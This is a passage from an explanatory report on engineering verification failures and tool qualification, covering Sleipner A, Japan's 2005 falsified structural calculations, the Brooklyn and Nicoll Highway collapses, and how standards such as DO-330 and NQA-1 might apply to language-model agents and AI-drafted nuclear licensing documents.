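Two engineers at Olav Olsen recalled a proposal to place a minimum amount of reinforcement at every level, whatever the analysis showed. This would have limited in advance how much steel the team could leave out based on the software's results, without anyone having to foresee the problem with the mesh. The team rejected the proposal because steel added cost and weight, and because they trusted the calculations. Whether that minimum would have saved the base depends on how much steel it involved, but continuing the existing stirrups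 would have added those 20 metres.

### The second platform, and Draugen

Statoil had promised customers gas from October 1993, and finding every flaw in the computer routines would have taken too long. According to Collins and colleagues, engineers therefore designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods used for the first Condeeps, and most of it was built before the new computer results arrived. Wackers describes a smaller change. In his account, the team kept the basic design but made it thicker, improved the tricell corners and checked the computer analysis by hand. They also ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading. The deck was installed on the new base in April 1993, and gas began to flow that August.

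Software could also have helped to catch the problem as it arose. In *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, SINTEF's Ivar Holand (1997) called for commercial programs to warn users automatically about the risk of errors. After the accident, engineers also analysed complicated areas of new platforms separately and in more detail, as Waagaard (1993) describes in *Non-Linear Finite Element Analysis in Offshore Concrete Structural Engineering Computing*.

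The Norwegian Petroleum Museum reports that the same error was in the base of another platform, Draugen, which Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. On the day of the sinking, the builder's representatives went to Shell's offices to explain the probable cause. Shell halted the work and had its own staff and outside experts analyse the design again. After about three months their results agreed with the builder's model tests, and construction resumed. Sigbjørn Egeland, who managed the project for Shell, recalled that from then on independent experts had to test every important conclusion.

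## Japan's falsified calculations, 2005: certified software and official plan review

Unlike the engineers who designed Sleipner A, Hidetsugu Aneha knew that his numbers were false. He had a design office near Tokyo and calculated the earthquake resistance of apartment blocks and hotels for other architects. He held a first-class architect's licence, which in Japan also covered structural engineering. The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport had certified the type of software that such designers used, and a public office or an authorised private company reviewed every design before construction.

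Neither the certified software nor the official plan review stopped him. *建築物の安全性確保のための建築行政のあり方について* (2006), a report by the ministry's advisory panel (社会資本整備審議会), lists 205 buildings he worked on, 99 of them with falsified calculations. *報告書* (2006), the final report of an emergency committee of inquiry (構造計算書偽装問題に関する緊急調査委員会), dates the start of the falsification to about 1998.

### How a weak building passed

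Designers of larger buildings in Japan have to show that the structure can survive a severe earthquake. The usual method compares two forces for each storey. Qu is the greatest sideways force that the storey can carry, and Qun is the force that the law requires it to carry. The storey passes if

Qu / Qun ≥ 1.

In an invented example, a storey must carry 10,000 kilonewtons. If the designer enters an earthquake half as strong as the law requires, the program calculates a required strength of only 5,000. A storey that can just carry 5,000 then gets a ratio of 1 and an "OK", although its real ratio is 0.5. It also needs less steel and concrete, which benefits a developer who wants a cheap building.

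According to the panel, Aneha lowered the earthquake and floor loads, overstated the strength of the concrete, and altered the printed results. He also replaced pages of the calculation reports. The head of the ministry's housing bureau told the committee in January 2006 that the early falsifications were timid and hard to spot. In later, much cruder ones, Aneha ran the program with reduced forces and attached the successful output to the back of the report.

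In 33 of the 99 buildings, the real ratio was below 0.5. The authorities treated 0.5 as the point at which a building might collapse in an earthquake of "upper 5" on Japan's intensity scale, which runs up to 7. The building law aims to prevent collapse even at upper 6 or 7. By the end of March 2006, local authorities had assessed 88 buildings with false or mistaken calculations, including a few by other designers. Of these buildings, 75 fell short of the legal minimum.

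These ratios are less exact than they look, because the law allowed several methods of calculation and some buildings that failed under the usual one passed under another. A Chiba University professor on the committee objected that the ministry had used the simplest method to decide whether people had to leave their homes. The housing chief replied that the ministry had used the method in each permit application, because lives were at risk and there was no time for a more elaborate one.

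### What reviewers left to the certificate

Certifying the program gave reviewers a reason to trust its arithmetic, but certification could not show what the designer had typed in or whether all the pages of a report came from the same run.

In practice, reviewers skipped much more than the arithmetic. The committee found that many had come to assume that the output of a certified program complied with the law, so they rarely examined the structural model or the calculation behind it. The committee's interim report, *中間報告* (2006), says more harshly that even technical staff trusted certified programs blindly and had not imagined that anyone would tamper with them. When the ministry inspected review offices after the scandal, it found failures in checks that a reviewer can do without a computer. Some offices had not looked for abnormal values among the calculated forces, and some had not properly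 compared the beam and column sizes in the calculations with those on the drawings.

The certificates were also out of date. Software companies told the committee that they had kept fixing bugs and adding new technical standards after certification, so designers were using programs that differed from the ones the ministry had examined.

Some of the architects who had hired Aneha said they had also relied on the permit. Only about 4% of Japanese architects worked on structural design, and the panel concluded that some of the lead architects could not have checked his work. Some apartment buyers had paid their own architect to check the structure, and that architect found nothing wrong either. Builders on site had doubts about drawings that did not meet the law, but nobody voiced those doubts.

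Many people blamed the private review companies, which had entered the market after a 1998 change in the law. Developers chose and paid them, and the committee found that some had drifted towards the quick, cheap reviews that developers liked. But public authorities missed the falsification too. Twenty-nine of them approved 42 of the 99 buildings, and six private companies approved the other 57. We can't tell from these counts which group was more careless without knowing how many of Aneha's designs each one reviewed. In a white paper, the ministry (MLIT) blamed the review system rather than privatisation. It pointed out that the share of buildings that received a final inspection had risen from about 38% to 73% between 1998 and 2004. The ministry had designed the privatisation and so had an interest in defending it, but the 42 buildings approved by public authorities support its argument.

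### From a suspicion to an evacuation

On Friday 28 October 2005, eHomes, one of the private review companies, told the ministry that it suspected false calculations for four buildings, all unfinished or not yet begun. On Monday 31 October, the ministry learned that finished buildings might be affected too. On 4 November it received the first calculation report, and on 11 November it received the documents it needed to recalculate two finished buildings. Staff then re-entered the structural data, member by member, and had results by late the next day. The ministry announced the falsification on 17 November.

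Committee members had heard that a review company reported a problem with Aneha's work to the ministry about 18 months earlier. The ministry asked the officials who had held the relevant posts, and all said they had received no such report. One member asked eHomes to produce a record of the warning if it had one.

Liability did little for the residents. Sellers of new homes were liable for structural defects for ten years, but the seller of 11 apartment buildings at risk of collapse went bankrupt. The owners still owed mortgages on flats they could not live in. Only about a tenth of new homes had insurance for such defects, and the policies excluded deliberate wrongdoing. The maximum fine under the building law was ¥500,000, a few thousand dollars. Shavell's theory supports compulsory checks in this kind of situation.

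Aneha lost his licence in December 2005 and later received a five-year prison sentence. The ministry closed eHomes's review business. It also suspended another company's reviews of larger buildings for three months and disciplined 18 qualified reviewers.

### The reform of 2007 and what it cost

The problem extended beyond Aneha. The ministry had 103 other designs approved by private companies recalculated, and found grounds for doubt in 15. In Hokkaido, investigators found 29 falsified calculations by a designer who had no connection with Aneha.

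Parliament revised the Building Standard Law in June 2006, and the main changes took effect on 20 June 2007. *Revised Building Standard Law and the Present Conditions of the Correspondence* (Sumi, 2007) divides them into more detailed technical provisions, a system for judging structural calculations, new certification of software, and stricter examination and inspection. The judging system added a second structural review for buildings above a certain height and others that need advanced analysis. Designers who used a certified program would submit their input data electronically, and the second reviewer would rerun the calculation. Apartment blocks of three or more storeys also needed an inspection during construction.

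Rerunning the calculation exposes an altered result or a report assembled from two different runs. As with the floor beam and Sleipner A, it does not expose an error in the input. To find an input error, a reviewer has to compare the input with the drawings, the building's use and the law. The committee's interim report had warned against making reviewers recalculate everything. It recommended interviewing designers and using force diagrams that an expert could judge at a glance.

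The reform slowed building sharply. The Japan Times' *Decline in housing may hit GDP* (2007) reports that approval could take 70 days, up from 21, and that housing starts fell 23.4% in July and 43.3% in August. The Tokyo Reporter gives falls of 44% for September and 35% for October, and adds that the government cut its growth forecast from 2.1% to 1.3%, partly because of housing. The Japan Times' *Slowdown in housing starts* (2008) reports that November starts were down 27% on the year before, with condominium starts down 63.9%, and that many construction firms had gone bankrupt.

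The five monthly falls add up to about 1.7 months of normal building, or some 52 days. Stricter checking had raised the longest approval time by 49 days, to 70. If every project took the maximum time, this delay could explain nearly all of the missing starts, and most of the homes were built late rather than never built. But many projects should have needed less than 70 days, and a rush to get approvals in June, before the new rules applied, had also led some building to start earlier.

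Much of the remainder probably came from how the government introduced the reform. Sumi writes that the revised law made no essential technical change and blames the confusion on a lack of publicity. A year after the reform, JSCA, Japan's association of structural engineers, complained in *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008) that some reviewers misunderstood the purpose of the rules and demanded needless work. The engineers stood to gain from lighter review, but they did not ask to end the second review. They wanted reviewers to apply it as intended, with someone as able as the designer judging whether the designer's decisions were sound.

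The ministry's staff had recalculated two suspect buildings in about two days, much less time than the procedure around the structural check took.

### Software that reviews permit applications

Some governments now use software for part of the review, which could shorten that queue. Singapore opened its CORENET X platform in December 2023. Designers submit a BIM model in a standard format, and several government agencies examine it together. Automated checks apply fixed rules to the model's data. Agency officials decide whether to approve the project, and a registered architect or engineer remains responsible for the design.

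In April 2025, three months after fires destroyed thousands of homes in Los Angeles, the governor of California announced that the city and county would receive an AI tool from Archistar, an Australian company. The tool uses computer vision and machine learning to interpret building plans, then applies automated rules drawn from zoning and building codes. Applicants can run it before they submit their plans, and public officials still decide on the permit.

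A fixed rule works well for checking a requirement such as a minimum corridor width, as long as the width in the model is right. If the model gives 1.2 metres but the builders' drawing shows 0.9, the corridor passes and the builders make it too narrow. Software can extract the width from the drawing instead of relying on the designer's entry, but if it misreads the drawing, the rule will give a definite result based on the wrong number. Neither method shows that a floor load or soil strength is true, and the numbers in Aneha's falsified reports also satisfied the rules.

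Time saved is the easiest benefit of these tools to measure, but it doesn't measure safety. To judge safety, a city needs to know what share of faulty designs the software passes, which its staff can learn only by rechecking approved plans as well as flagged ones. Japan's ministry dealt with a similar problem after the scandal by selecting 400 mid- and high-rise apartment buildings at random and having their structural safety verified again. A city could likewise recheck a random sample of the plans its software has approved.

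If an applicant has already corrected a plan until the software accepts it, the city gains almost nothing by running the same software again.

### Brooklyn, November 2026

Even careful human review may cover less than the public assumes. On 11 November 2026, a three-storey apartment building on Flatbush Avenue in Brooklyn collapsed into the excavation next door, killing eight people, two of them children. New York's Department of Buildings had approved the excavation plans. Nobody has reported that AI played a part in the design or review.

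Brand (2026) reports in *Engineers question city-approved plans after Brooklyn building collapse* that the approved plans required rakers, sloping steel braces that hold back the ground and neighbouring foundations, everywhere around the site except beside the building that fell. Crews were to cut the soil there back from the building's foundation at 45 degrees, to a depth of about 15 feet. The pit would therefore reach its full depth about 15 feet from the foundation, and the wedge of soil left in between would have to support the building.

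Three structural engineers who saw the plans were surprised that the city had accepted them. One of them, Abi Agheyere of Drexel University, noted that the building was 94 years old and had a rubble foundation. A fourth engineer, Eugene Gurevich, disagreed and said that steel is not always necessary as long as nobody digs under the foundation. The department said the design was standard industry practice.

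Brand (2026) writes in *NYC inspectors shut down 36 jobsites linked to fatal Flatbush building collapse* that the soil engineer's report had recommended underpinning (strengthening or deepening an existing foundation), but the approved plans left it out. A separate report on the neighbouring building described cracks in its façade and noted that the inspectors had no detailed information about its foundation. They had examined the building only from the pavement and other properties.

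By 1 December, the department had not announced a cause. Engineers who reviewed the plans, photographs and videos thought that the excavation had almost certainly undermined the foundation. The crew may have followed unsafe plans, or it may have dug deeper than the plans allowed. A union official suggested that the crew was preparing for a nine-storey building, which the owners had applied for in September and the city had not approved. If the crew dug too deep, the failure was on site, and a better plan review might not have prevented it. The owners had hired a special inspector to monitor the excavation, and the demolition contractor had already ignored a stop-work order.

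The department's account of its review shows that a permit proves little about a design's safety. A spokesman said that the project engineer was responsible for making sure the plans were safe before submitting them. The department then did what it calls a full plan exam and found that the design complied with the city's requirements. A design can comply and still be unsafe if the requirements leave the engineer to choose between bracing, underpinning and a bare slope. In Japan, too, the committee found that the public believed a building permit meant the design had been thoroughly checked, although the system had always left the main responsibility with the architect.

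A reviewer in Brooklyn would have done better to ask why one neighbour needed no support when all the others did. The reviewer could have spotted this by comparing the four sides of the plan, without calculating anything, and the soil report would have made the omission harder to accept. Software that compares documents might be good at finding this kind of mismatch, but an engineer would still have to decide whether the slope was safe.

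After the collapse, the city inspected 167 projects linked to companies and people who had worked at the site. It stopped some or all work at 36 of them. Inspectors found clear damage to neighbouring properties at two sites in the Bronx, and unsafe or unapproved excavation, earthwork or shoring at five others. The inspections may have protected people living next to those sites. For the victims in Flatbush, only accountability remains, and *Flatbush building collapse victims may face long, uncertain road to accountability* (Brand, 2026) reports that it could take years and that prosecutions for construction deaths are rare.

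## Tool qualification in aviation and nuclear engineering: prove the tool or check each result

Japan's plan reviewers treated a certificate for the software as a reason not to examine its results. Aircraft and nuclear engineers may also skip checking a tool's results, but only when written rules allow it. They can either check everything an unproven tool produces or skip those checks by proving the tool beforehand, which is called tool qualification.

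### The aviation rule

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft, and DO-330 is its companion for the tools developers use to write and test that software. A team must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process "without its output being verified", according to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an unofficial paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the bodies that publish both standards.

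An aircraft project may not need to qualify a tool that could do great harm if people check the tool's output. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, could put an error into every program it handles, but typical aircraft projects don't qualify their compilers because they test the resulting software. A program that generates code from diagrams could also do great harm, and it needs the strictest qualification for the most critical software if nobody reviews the code against the diagrams.

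Tools that only look for errors can miss an error but cannot insert one. For these tools, the condition for avoiding qualification is harder to meet, because someone has to repeat or confirm the work that the tool took over. Reading a report that lists no errors is not enough, since the report would look the same if the tool had missed every error.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts this approach to tools as one way to comply, though not the only one. It cites the rule without quoting it. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European version, and the two regulators harmonised the documents as far as practicable.

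If a tool needs qualification, it gets one of DO-330's five tool qualification levels (TQLs), depending on what the tool could do to the software and how serious a failure of that software would be. Failure of level A software could be catastrophic, while failure of level D software would have minor effects. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, lists the TQL for each combination, and its list matches a conversion table in the FAA's circular.

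| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when the team also drops other steps because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when the team drops no other steps | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives and a TQL-5 tool only 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are TQL-5, and at that level it is enough to test the tool from the outside, without showing how the developer built it.

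### The nuclear rule

US nuclear plants must follow federal quality rules known as Appendix B, and engineers commonly meet them by following NQA-1, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The *Safety Software QA Program Review Checklist (NQA-1 2008)* from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US energy department sites, quotes the standard's clause on design software, which requires a program's acceptability to be "preverified or the results verified with the design analysis for each application". This is close to the aviation rule, but it is the better model for buildings because it covers engineering calculations directly.

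An engineer who chooses to verify each result can use a hand calculation, a comparable program that others have proved, or published data. These methods differ in which errors they can find. As with Sleipner A, a hand calculation can expose an error in the model that a second solver would reproduce.

An engineer who chooses to check the program beforehand often has to verify commercial software whose maker doesn't follow the nuclear quality rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, issued a guide for this situation, *Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Design and Analysis Computer Programs for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). Slides from the NRC list four ways to gain confidence in such a program: test it, survey the supplier, witness the supplier's work, or rely on its track record. The buyer then accepts the program only for certain types of calculation and ranges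 of input, and controls every new version.

The choice between the two depends partly on cost. Suppose proving a program costs $60,000 and checking one analysis by hand costs $300. If both find errors equally well, proving the program is cheaper if a firm expects to run more than 200 analyses with it.

### The automotive table

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, also requires less tool qualification when errors in the tool's output are likely to be caught. The user first decides whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected. The user then judges how likely it is that someone or something will prevent or detect the tool's wrong output. These two judgments determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TCL1 requires no qualification, and TCL3 requires the most convincing evidence.

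| Could the tool cause or miss a safety-related error? | High confidence in detection | Medium confidence | Low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Yes | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The standard does not apply to buildings, but its table works well for the invented beam agent. The agent could size the steel for a wrong floor load, so the answer in the first column is yes. If a second engineer works out the load on every beam from the purpose of the room, confidence in detecting the error is high and the agent is at TCL1. If nobody does, it is at TCL3.

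Suppose the second engineer checks one beam in five, chosen at random. This will almost certainly catch an error that affects the whole floor, but it has a four in five chance of missing an error on a single beam. A careful firm would judge the check by its chance of catching the single-beam error.

The table's weak point is that the firm judges its own checking. A manager who overrates the reviewers will put the agent at TCL1 and not qualify it. Until 2005, the review offices in Japan would probably have rated their own detection as high.

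### An agent that writes the solver's input

Suppose an agent writes the input file for a qualified solver, including the supports, the materials and the load on every beam. The solver's qualification does not cover that file. Under the aviation test, the agent needs qualification unless someone verifies the file or its results, because the agent automates a required step and could insert an error.

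Some familiar checks do not count as verification here either. Engineers often confirm that the forces at the supports add up to the total load. For sixty of the 9-metre beams, each carrying 30 kilonewtons per metre, the total is 16,200 kilonewtons. If the agent enters 20 for all of them, the supports add up to 10,800, which matches the total load in the file. The check is useful only if the engineer compares the supports with a total worked out separately. Even then, the same error in a single beam would change the total by only 90 kilonewtons, or 0.6%, which an engineer could easily put down to rounding.

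A firm can also leave the agent unqualified and qualify a small conventional program that checks the agent's files. The program might compare each floor load with a table of loads for offices, corridors and storerooms. It would catch the 20 that should have been 30, but not a storeroom that someone had labelled as an office. DO-330 gives guidance on verifying an unqualified tool's output with a qualified one. Because the checking program can miss errors but not insert them, it would need TQL-4 or TQL-5 in aviation terms, while an unchecked agent working on the most critical designs would need TQL-1.

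The aviation levels also set less strict requirements for a language model that reviews work than for one that writes it. If the model only looks for errors and the team keeps all its other checks, TQL-5 would let a firm test it from the outside, without evidence about how the vendor trained it. If the team drops other checks because the model seems good, a stricter level applies for the most critical work.

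### Why language models are hard to qualify

A conventional solver gives the same answer whenever it receives the same file. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so identical requests can produce different input files. Vendors can reduce this variation, though small rounding differences on shared computers may still change an answer. Repeatability would not be enough for qualification, because a model that always gives the same answer to one request might still give a wrong answer when an engineer words the request slightly differently.

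This makes the range of inputs a harder problem than the random variation. A nuclear engineer can accept a pipe-stress program for certain pipe shapes, temperatures and pressures, and reject any job outside those limits. Nobody can set such limits for everything an engineer might type or every drawing and soil report an agent might read. A firm can narrow the task, for example by having the agent fill in a fixed form from one kind of document. This makes qualification more realistic but gives up some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

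Updates are the third difficulty. Under the FAA's circular, a company that changes a qualified tool, or the environment in which it runs, should analyse the impact of the change. With conventional software, engineers can see which code changed and retest whatever depends on it. When a vendor retrains a language model, millions or billions of its internal numbers may change at once, and nobody can yet identify which tasks are affected, so the firm has to repeat the whole test. In the cost example, four updates a year at $60,000 each would raise the break-even point from 200 analyses in total to 800 a year. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor might also update it without telling the firm, which would then be relying on evidence about a different tool. Japan's certified programs had the same problem after years of bug fixes.

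Aviation's stricter levels would be even harder to meet. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that for TQL-1 to TQL-4, the tools developers use to build or verify a tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. For a language model, this requirement could also cover the software that trained it and the programs that selected its training data.

### What a frozen version and a fixed test would establish

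A firm could get around the update problem by fixing one version of the model, its instructions and its connected software, and then testing that version on a set of tasks with known answers. If the agent completes n independent tasks without a dangerous error, the highest error rate p that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

After 300 clean tasks, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The firm would need about 3,000 clean tasks to show that the rate is below 0.1%, as assumed earlier for the beam agent, and about 15,000 to show that it is below 0.02%, as assumed with the constraint in place. The tasks also have to be independent. Sixty beams that all take their load from the same drawing note count as little more than one task.

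Such a test would give evidence about how often this version fails on work like the test set, which is more than most firms have for a junior engineer on the first day. It would also catch a version that is plainly unfit. Running the same tasks again after an update would show whether the new version had become worse at them.

Passing a set of test tasks would not show how the agent handles an unusual building. When engineers test a solver at several points, they have some reason to trust it between those points, because they know which equations it solves. They have no comparable theory for a language model, so passing tests on 8-metre and 10-metre beams is weaker evidence about a 9-metre beam with an oddly worded load note. The evidence is also weaker if the firm keeps adjusting the agent until it passes, or if the tasks were in the model's training data. Freezing the agent also means the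 firm keeps the old version's faults while competitors use a better one.

For these reasons, a fixed test is a good way to decide whether an agent may do a job and how closely someone should check its work. But it is too weak to replace those checks for structural members that people's lives depend on. Using a qualified checking program and having an engineer work out the loads separately would cost less than 15,000 test tasks with known answers, and both checks would still be valid after the next update.

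### What the regulators have said

Aviation regulators and standards bodies have concentrated mainly on AI in aircraft and flight operations. The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes between models that are fixed after training and models that keep learning in service. EASA opened a consultation on detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in November 2025. A joint group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been drafting a process standard for machine learning in aeronautical products (ARP6983/ED-324), beginning with models trained before use. A language model that helps an engineer write solver input is a different problem, but the preference for fixed models applies there too.

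The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas could need clarification. That conclusion was still on its web page in November 2026, although the NRC now calls the technology "super intelligence" there. The conclusion is plausible for design programs, because the choice between proving a program and verifying its results does not depend on how the program works. But it is much less clear what would count as proving a language model.

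### AI-drafted nuclear licensing documents

Nuclear companies are already using language models for documents that regulators rely on. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool Gordian had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, which would normally take a team four to six weeks.

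Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes how Gordian worked from a safety analysis and other source documents that experts had written. It retrieved passages from them and wrote text with citations, following instructions that experts had prepared for each step. It also flagged missing and inconsistent information. An expert then reviewed the result and, according to a department spokesperson, found it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft.

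In the nuclear rule's terms, the department chose to verify the result rather than prove the tool. This was sensible because the tool had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. For example, a reactor part might normally run at up to 700°C and have a safety limit of 900°C. A draft that gives 900°C as the top of the normal range removes the whole margin, even though the number comes from a real source and is cited correctly. A reviewer who only checks that each number appears in the cited document will miss the error.

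*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that errors like this make AI drafting dangerous. Even experts find it hard to review convincing text with subtle mistakes, and they may trust the machine too much. Careful review could also take longer than writing the document without AI. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI in this work.

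Some of its evidence is out of date. It cites a test of factual questions on which GPT-4o scored below 50%, and a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Models have improved greatly since then, and retrieving passages from supplied documents is easier than answering from memory. The point about review time is unresolved, because the Department of Energy compared only drafting times. The AI saves time overall only if the extra checking takes less than the four to six weeks saved in drafting. Progress is also uneven. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) studied language models for requests to amend existing licences and found that they did not yet perform as well as it wanted.

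AI Now's better argument is that a licensing document exists to show that the people responsible for a reactor understand its risks and can control them. If an AI writes the hazard analysis and a tired engineer signs it, the operator may not know why the plant is safe, even if every sentence is correct. Graydon and Lehman, two NASA researchers whose 2025 study the institute cites, similarly warned that automating safety arguments changes the human's role in ways that could "set the human up to fail". The Gordian demonstration largely avoids this problem because people had already done the safety analysis and the AI put it into another format. The objection would apply fully to an AI that decided which accidents to analyse.

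Applicants are legally responsible for the information they give the NRC, whether a person or software drafted it. Federal regulations in the eCFR require that information to be "complete and accurate in all material respects".

Meanwhile, the regulator has begun to use AI too. The NRC is testing a generative AI tool in its review of an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot in licensing reviews. Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, credited AI with shorter reviews. A few months earlier, Sall had said in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) that adopting AI too fast "would actually set us back". The agency is also under pressure to work quickly, because a presidential order of May 2025 gives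 it at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor.

The Department of Energy plans to add an AI "reviewing agent" that compares AI-written documents with NRC guidance before anyone submits them. An application could then go from an AI author to an AI reviewer, then to a regulator who reads it with AI assistance. If the models involved share a weakness, such as confusing limits with operating ranges, the resulting errors could get past every stage. The human expert adds most by checking the original safety analysis for the critical limits before reading the draft.

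## The Nicoll Highway collapse, 2004: monitoring that gave warning and was not acted on

Engineers who dig deep pits cannot settle everything before work starts, because they learn what the soil is like only as they dig. Many use the observational method, which the American engineer Ralph Peck set out in a 1969 lecture. They design for the most likely conditions instead of the worst ones, decide in advance which measurements would show worse conditions, and prepare a response to each. Then they measure during construction and change the design if they have to.

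Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground engineering, allows the observational method only if, before construction, the designers set limits of acceptable behaviour, show that the ground will probably stay within them, and plan what to do if it doesn't. Staff must also be able to read and interpret the instruments early enough for the planned response to succeed. Peck ruled the method out where builders cannot change the design during construction. The method is also poorly suited to structures that fail suddenly, because the warning may come too late.

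On site, the limits are usually trigger levels. If engineers expect a wall to move 100 millimetres, for example, they might take readings more often at 70 and stop digging at 100 until the crew has added more support.

### Two design errors in soft clay

In 2004 Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) was building an underground railway beside the Nicoll Highway. Its contractor, a joint venture of Nishimatsu and Lum Chang, designed and built the temporary works, including the walls that held back the soil. The trench was to be 33 metres deep, the deepest in Singapore's marine clay, according to the Committee of Inquiry's interim report, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004). As the crew dug, they placed steel struts across the trench to hold its two concrete walls apart. Most struts pressed against a waler, a steel beam that runs along the wall and spreads the force.

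The walls gave way at about 3.30 pm on 20 April, when nine of the ten levels of struts were in place and the trench was about 30 metres deep. Four people died, and part of the six-lane highway sank by up to 13 metres. Three cranes, a truck and a cement mixer fell in from the worksite, but no motorists were on the part of the road that collapsed. Tunnels and Tunnelling reports that traffic lights further up the road had only just turned green, so drivers had time to stop.

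The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005), which summarises the final report, traces the collapse to two design errors. One was in how the designers modelled the clay in PLAXIS, a finite element program for soil. Soil gets much of its strength from friction between its grains, which depends on how hard they press together. Water moves through soft clay very slowly, so when the load on the clay increases, the trapped water takes up some of it. The grains then press together less, and the clay is weaker.

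Designers could enter the clay's measured strength directly (Method B) or enter its friction properties and let the program work out the strength (Method A). In the simple soil model they used, Method A amounts to

strength = p′ × sin φ′

where p′ is the average pressure between the grains and φ′ is the friction angle. The model held p′ constant under load, although in real soft clay it falls. Suppose p′ starts at 80 kilonewtons per square metre and sin φ′ is 0.4. The program calculates a strength of 32. If the rising water pressure cuts p′ to 68, the real strength is about 27, and the program has overstated it by 18%.

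*Case Histories of Failure of Deep Excavation* (Endicott, 2013) gives the same error for this kind of clay. It lowers the calculated force on the wall by only about 4% at any one stage of digging, but the errors build up over many stages. For this trench, Method A predicted about half the wall movement that Method B did, and underestimated the bending moment by a similar amount. Richard Davies, who investigated the collapse for the LTA, put the overstatement of strength much higher, at about 50%, but also found that the calculated bending moment was half what it should have been.

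Endicott writes that the program's manual recommended Method A, and concludes that engineers should not follow a manual without making sure that its advice suits the job.

A hand calculation is less conclusive here than it was for Sleipner A, because soil, walls and struts share the load according to their stiffness. Ng (2021), in *Revisiting Lessons Learned from the Nicoll Highway Collapse*, estimates the largest bending moment by hand at 1,600 kilonewton-metres per metre of wall, but warns that such methods give only the order of magnitude. Comparison with other projects might have been a better check. The walls were 0.8 metres thick, and Ng writes that a trench this deep in such poor ground would typically need walls about 1.5 metres thick.

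The other design error was in the connections between the struts and the walers. The designers overestimated how much of each waler would help carry a strut's force. Crews then left out some of the splays, the angled pieces that spread this force along the waler, and this raised the load on the affected connections by about 30%. The inquiry concluded that the support system was about 50% weaker than it should have been.

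After walers buckled in a nearby part of the trench in February 2004, the contractor replaced the flat plates that stiffened the walers at the connection with steel channels. The channels were about as strong as the plates but failed abruptly by swaying sideways. The committee thought the failure would probably have been slower and more local if plates had been used throughout. The repair therefore removed some of the warning time that the observational method depends on.

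### How the limits moved

The contractor had instruments at the place that later collapsed. Inclinometers measured how far the walls had moved at each depth, and gauges measured the force in one line of struts.

ENR's *Plenty of Blame to Go Around as Singapore Probes Collapse* (2004) reports that a wall elsewhere on the contract had moved 400 millimetres the year before the collapse. In September 2003 a professor told the LTA that the contractor was using the software incorrectly. According to the LTA's lawyer, the contractor's engineer replied that the LTA could not dictate the design of temporary works. Endicott instead dates the professor's warning to about three months before the collapse, and adds that the LTA's senior technical staff also pointed out how serious the problem was, but senior managers took no action.

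As the trench got deeper, the wall's movement passed the alarm level. The contractor responded with a back analysis, in which engineers adjust the computer model until it matches their measurements and then use it to make a new prediction. The contractor did this twice, and each time it raised the alarm level because the new prediction was higher.

Revising a prediction is a normal part of the observational method, but the revised model has to match all the readings. This model matched only the largest movement. The engineers had achieved that match by weakening the soil in the model, which raised the calculated forces in the struts while the measured forces were falling. The model also failed to reproduce the curve of the wall, which had already bent beyond its elastic limit. The committee wrote that back analysis becomes "a treacherous contrivance" when people use it to justify continuing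 work. All the experts at the inquiry agreed that work in that area should not have gone ahead on the basis of the second back analysis.

The struts gave a different kind of warning. A strut works like a very stiff spring, so its force should rise as the two walls move closer. At level 7, the walls kept moving closer, but the force hardly changed in late March and then fell in April, because something in the support system was giving way.

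No alarm went off, because the contractor had set the strut limits only to detect overloading. The lowest limit was 50% of the design load, and the measured strut at level 9 never went above 35%. The design required crews to jack each strut to 75% of its maximum force before locking it in place. Within an hour, the level 9 strut held only 15%. Struts at levels 7 and 8 had lost force in the same way one to two months before the collapse. By the end, all nine levels together supplied only 67% of the intended support, a shortfall that a minimum limit would have caught.

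The strut readings were also inaccurate. The Committee of Inquiry found that the specialists who supplied them lacked basic knowledge and experience, although both the contractor and the LTA relied heavily on their figures. But experts for both sides later agreed that the trends in the readings were correct, and they were enough to show that the struts were not working as designed.

### The last day

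On the evening of 17 April, the crew began to break out a layer of cement-stiffened soil that had been acting as a buried strut. The inquiry found that staff had not read inclinometers at key locations every day during critical periods.

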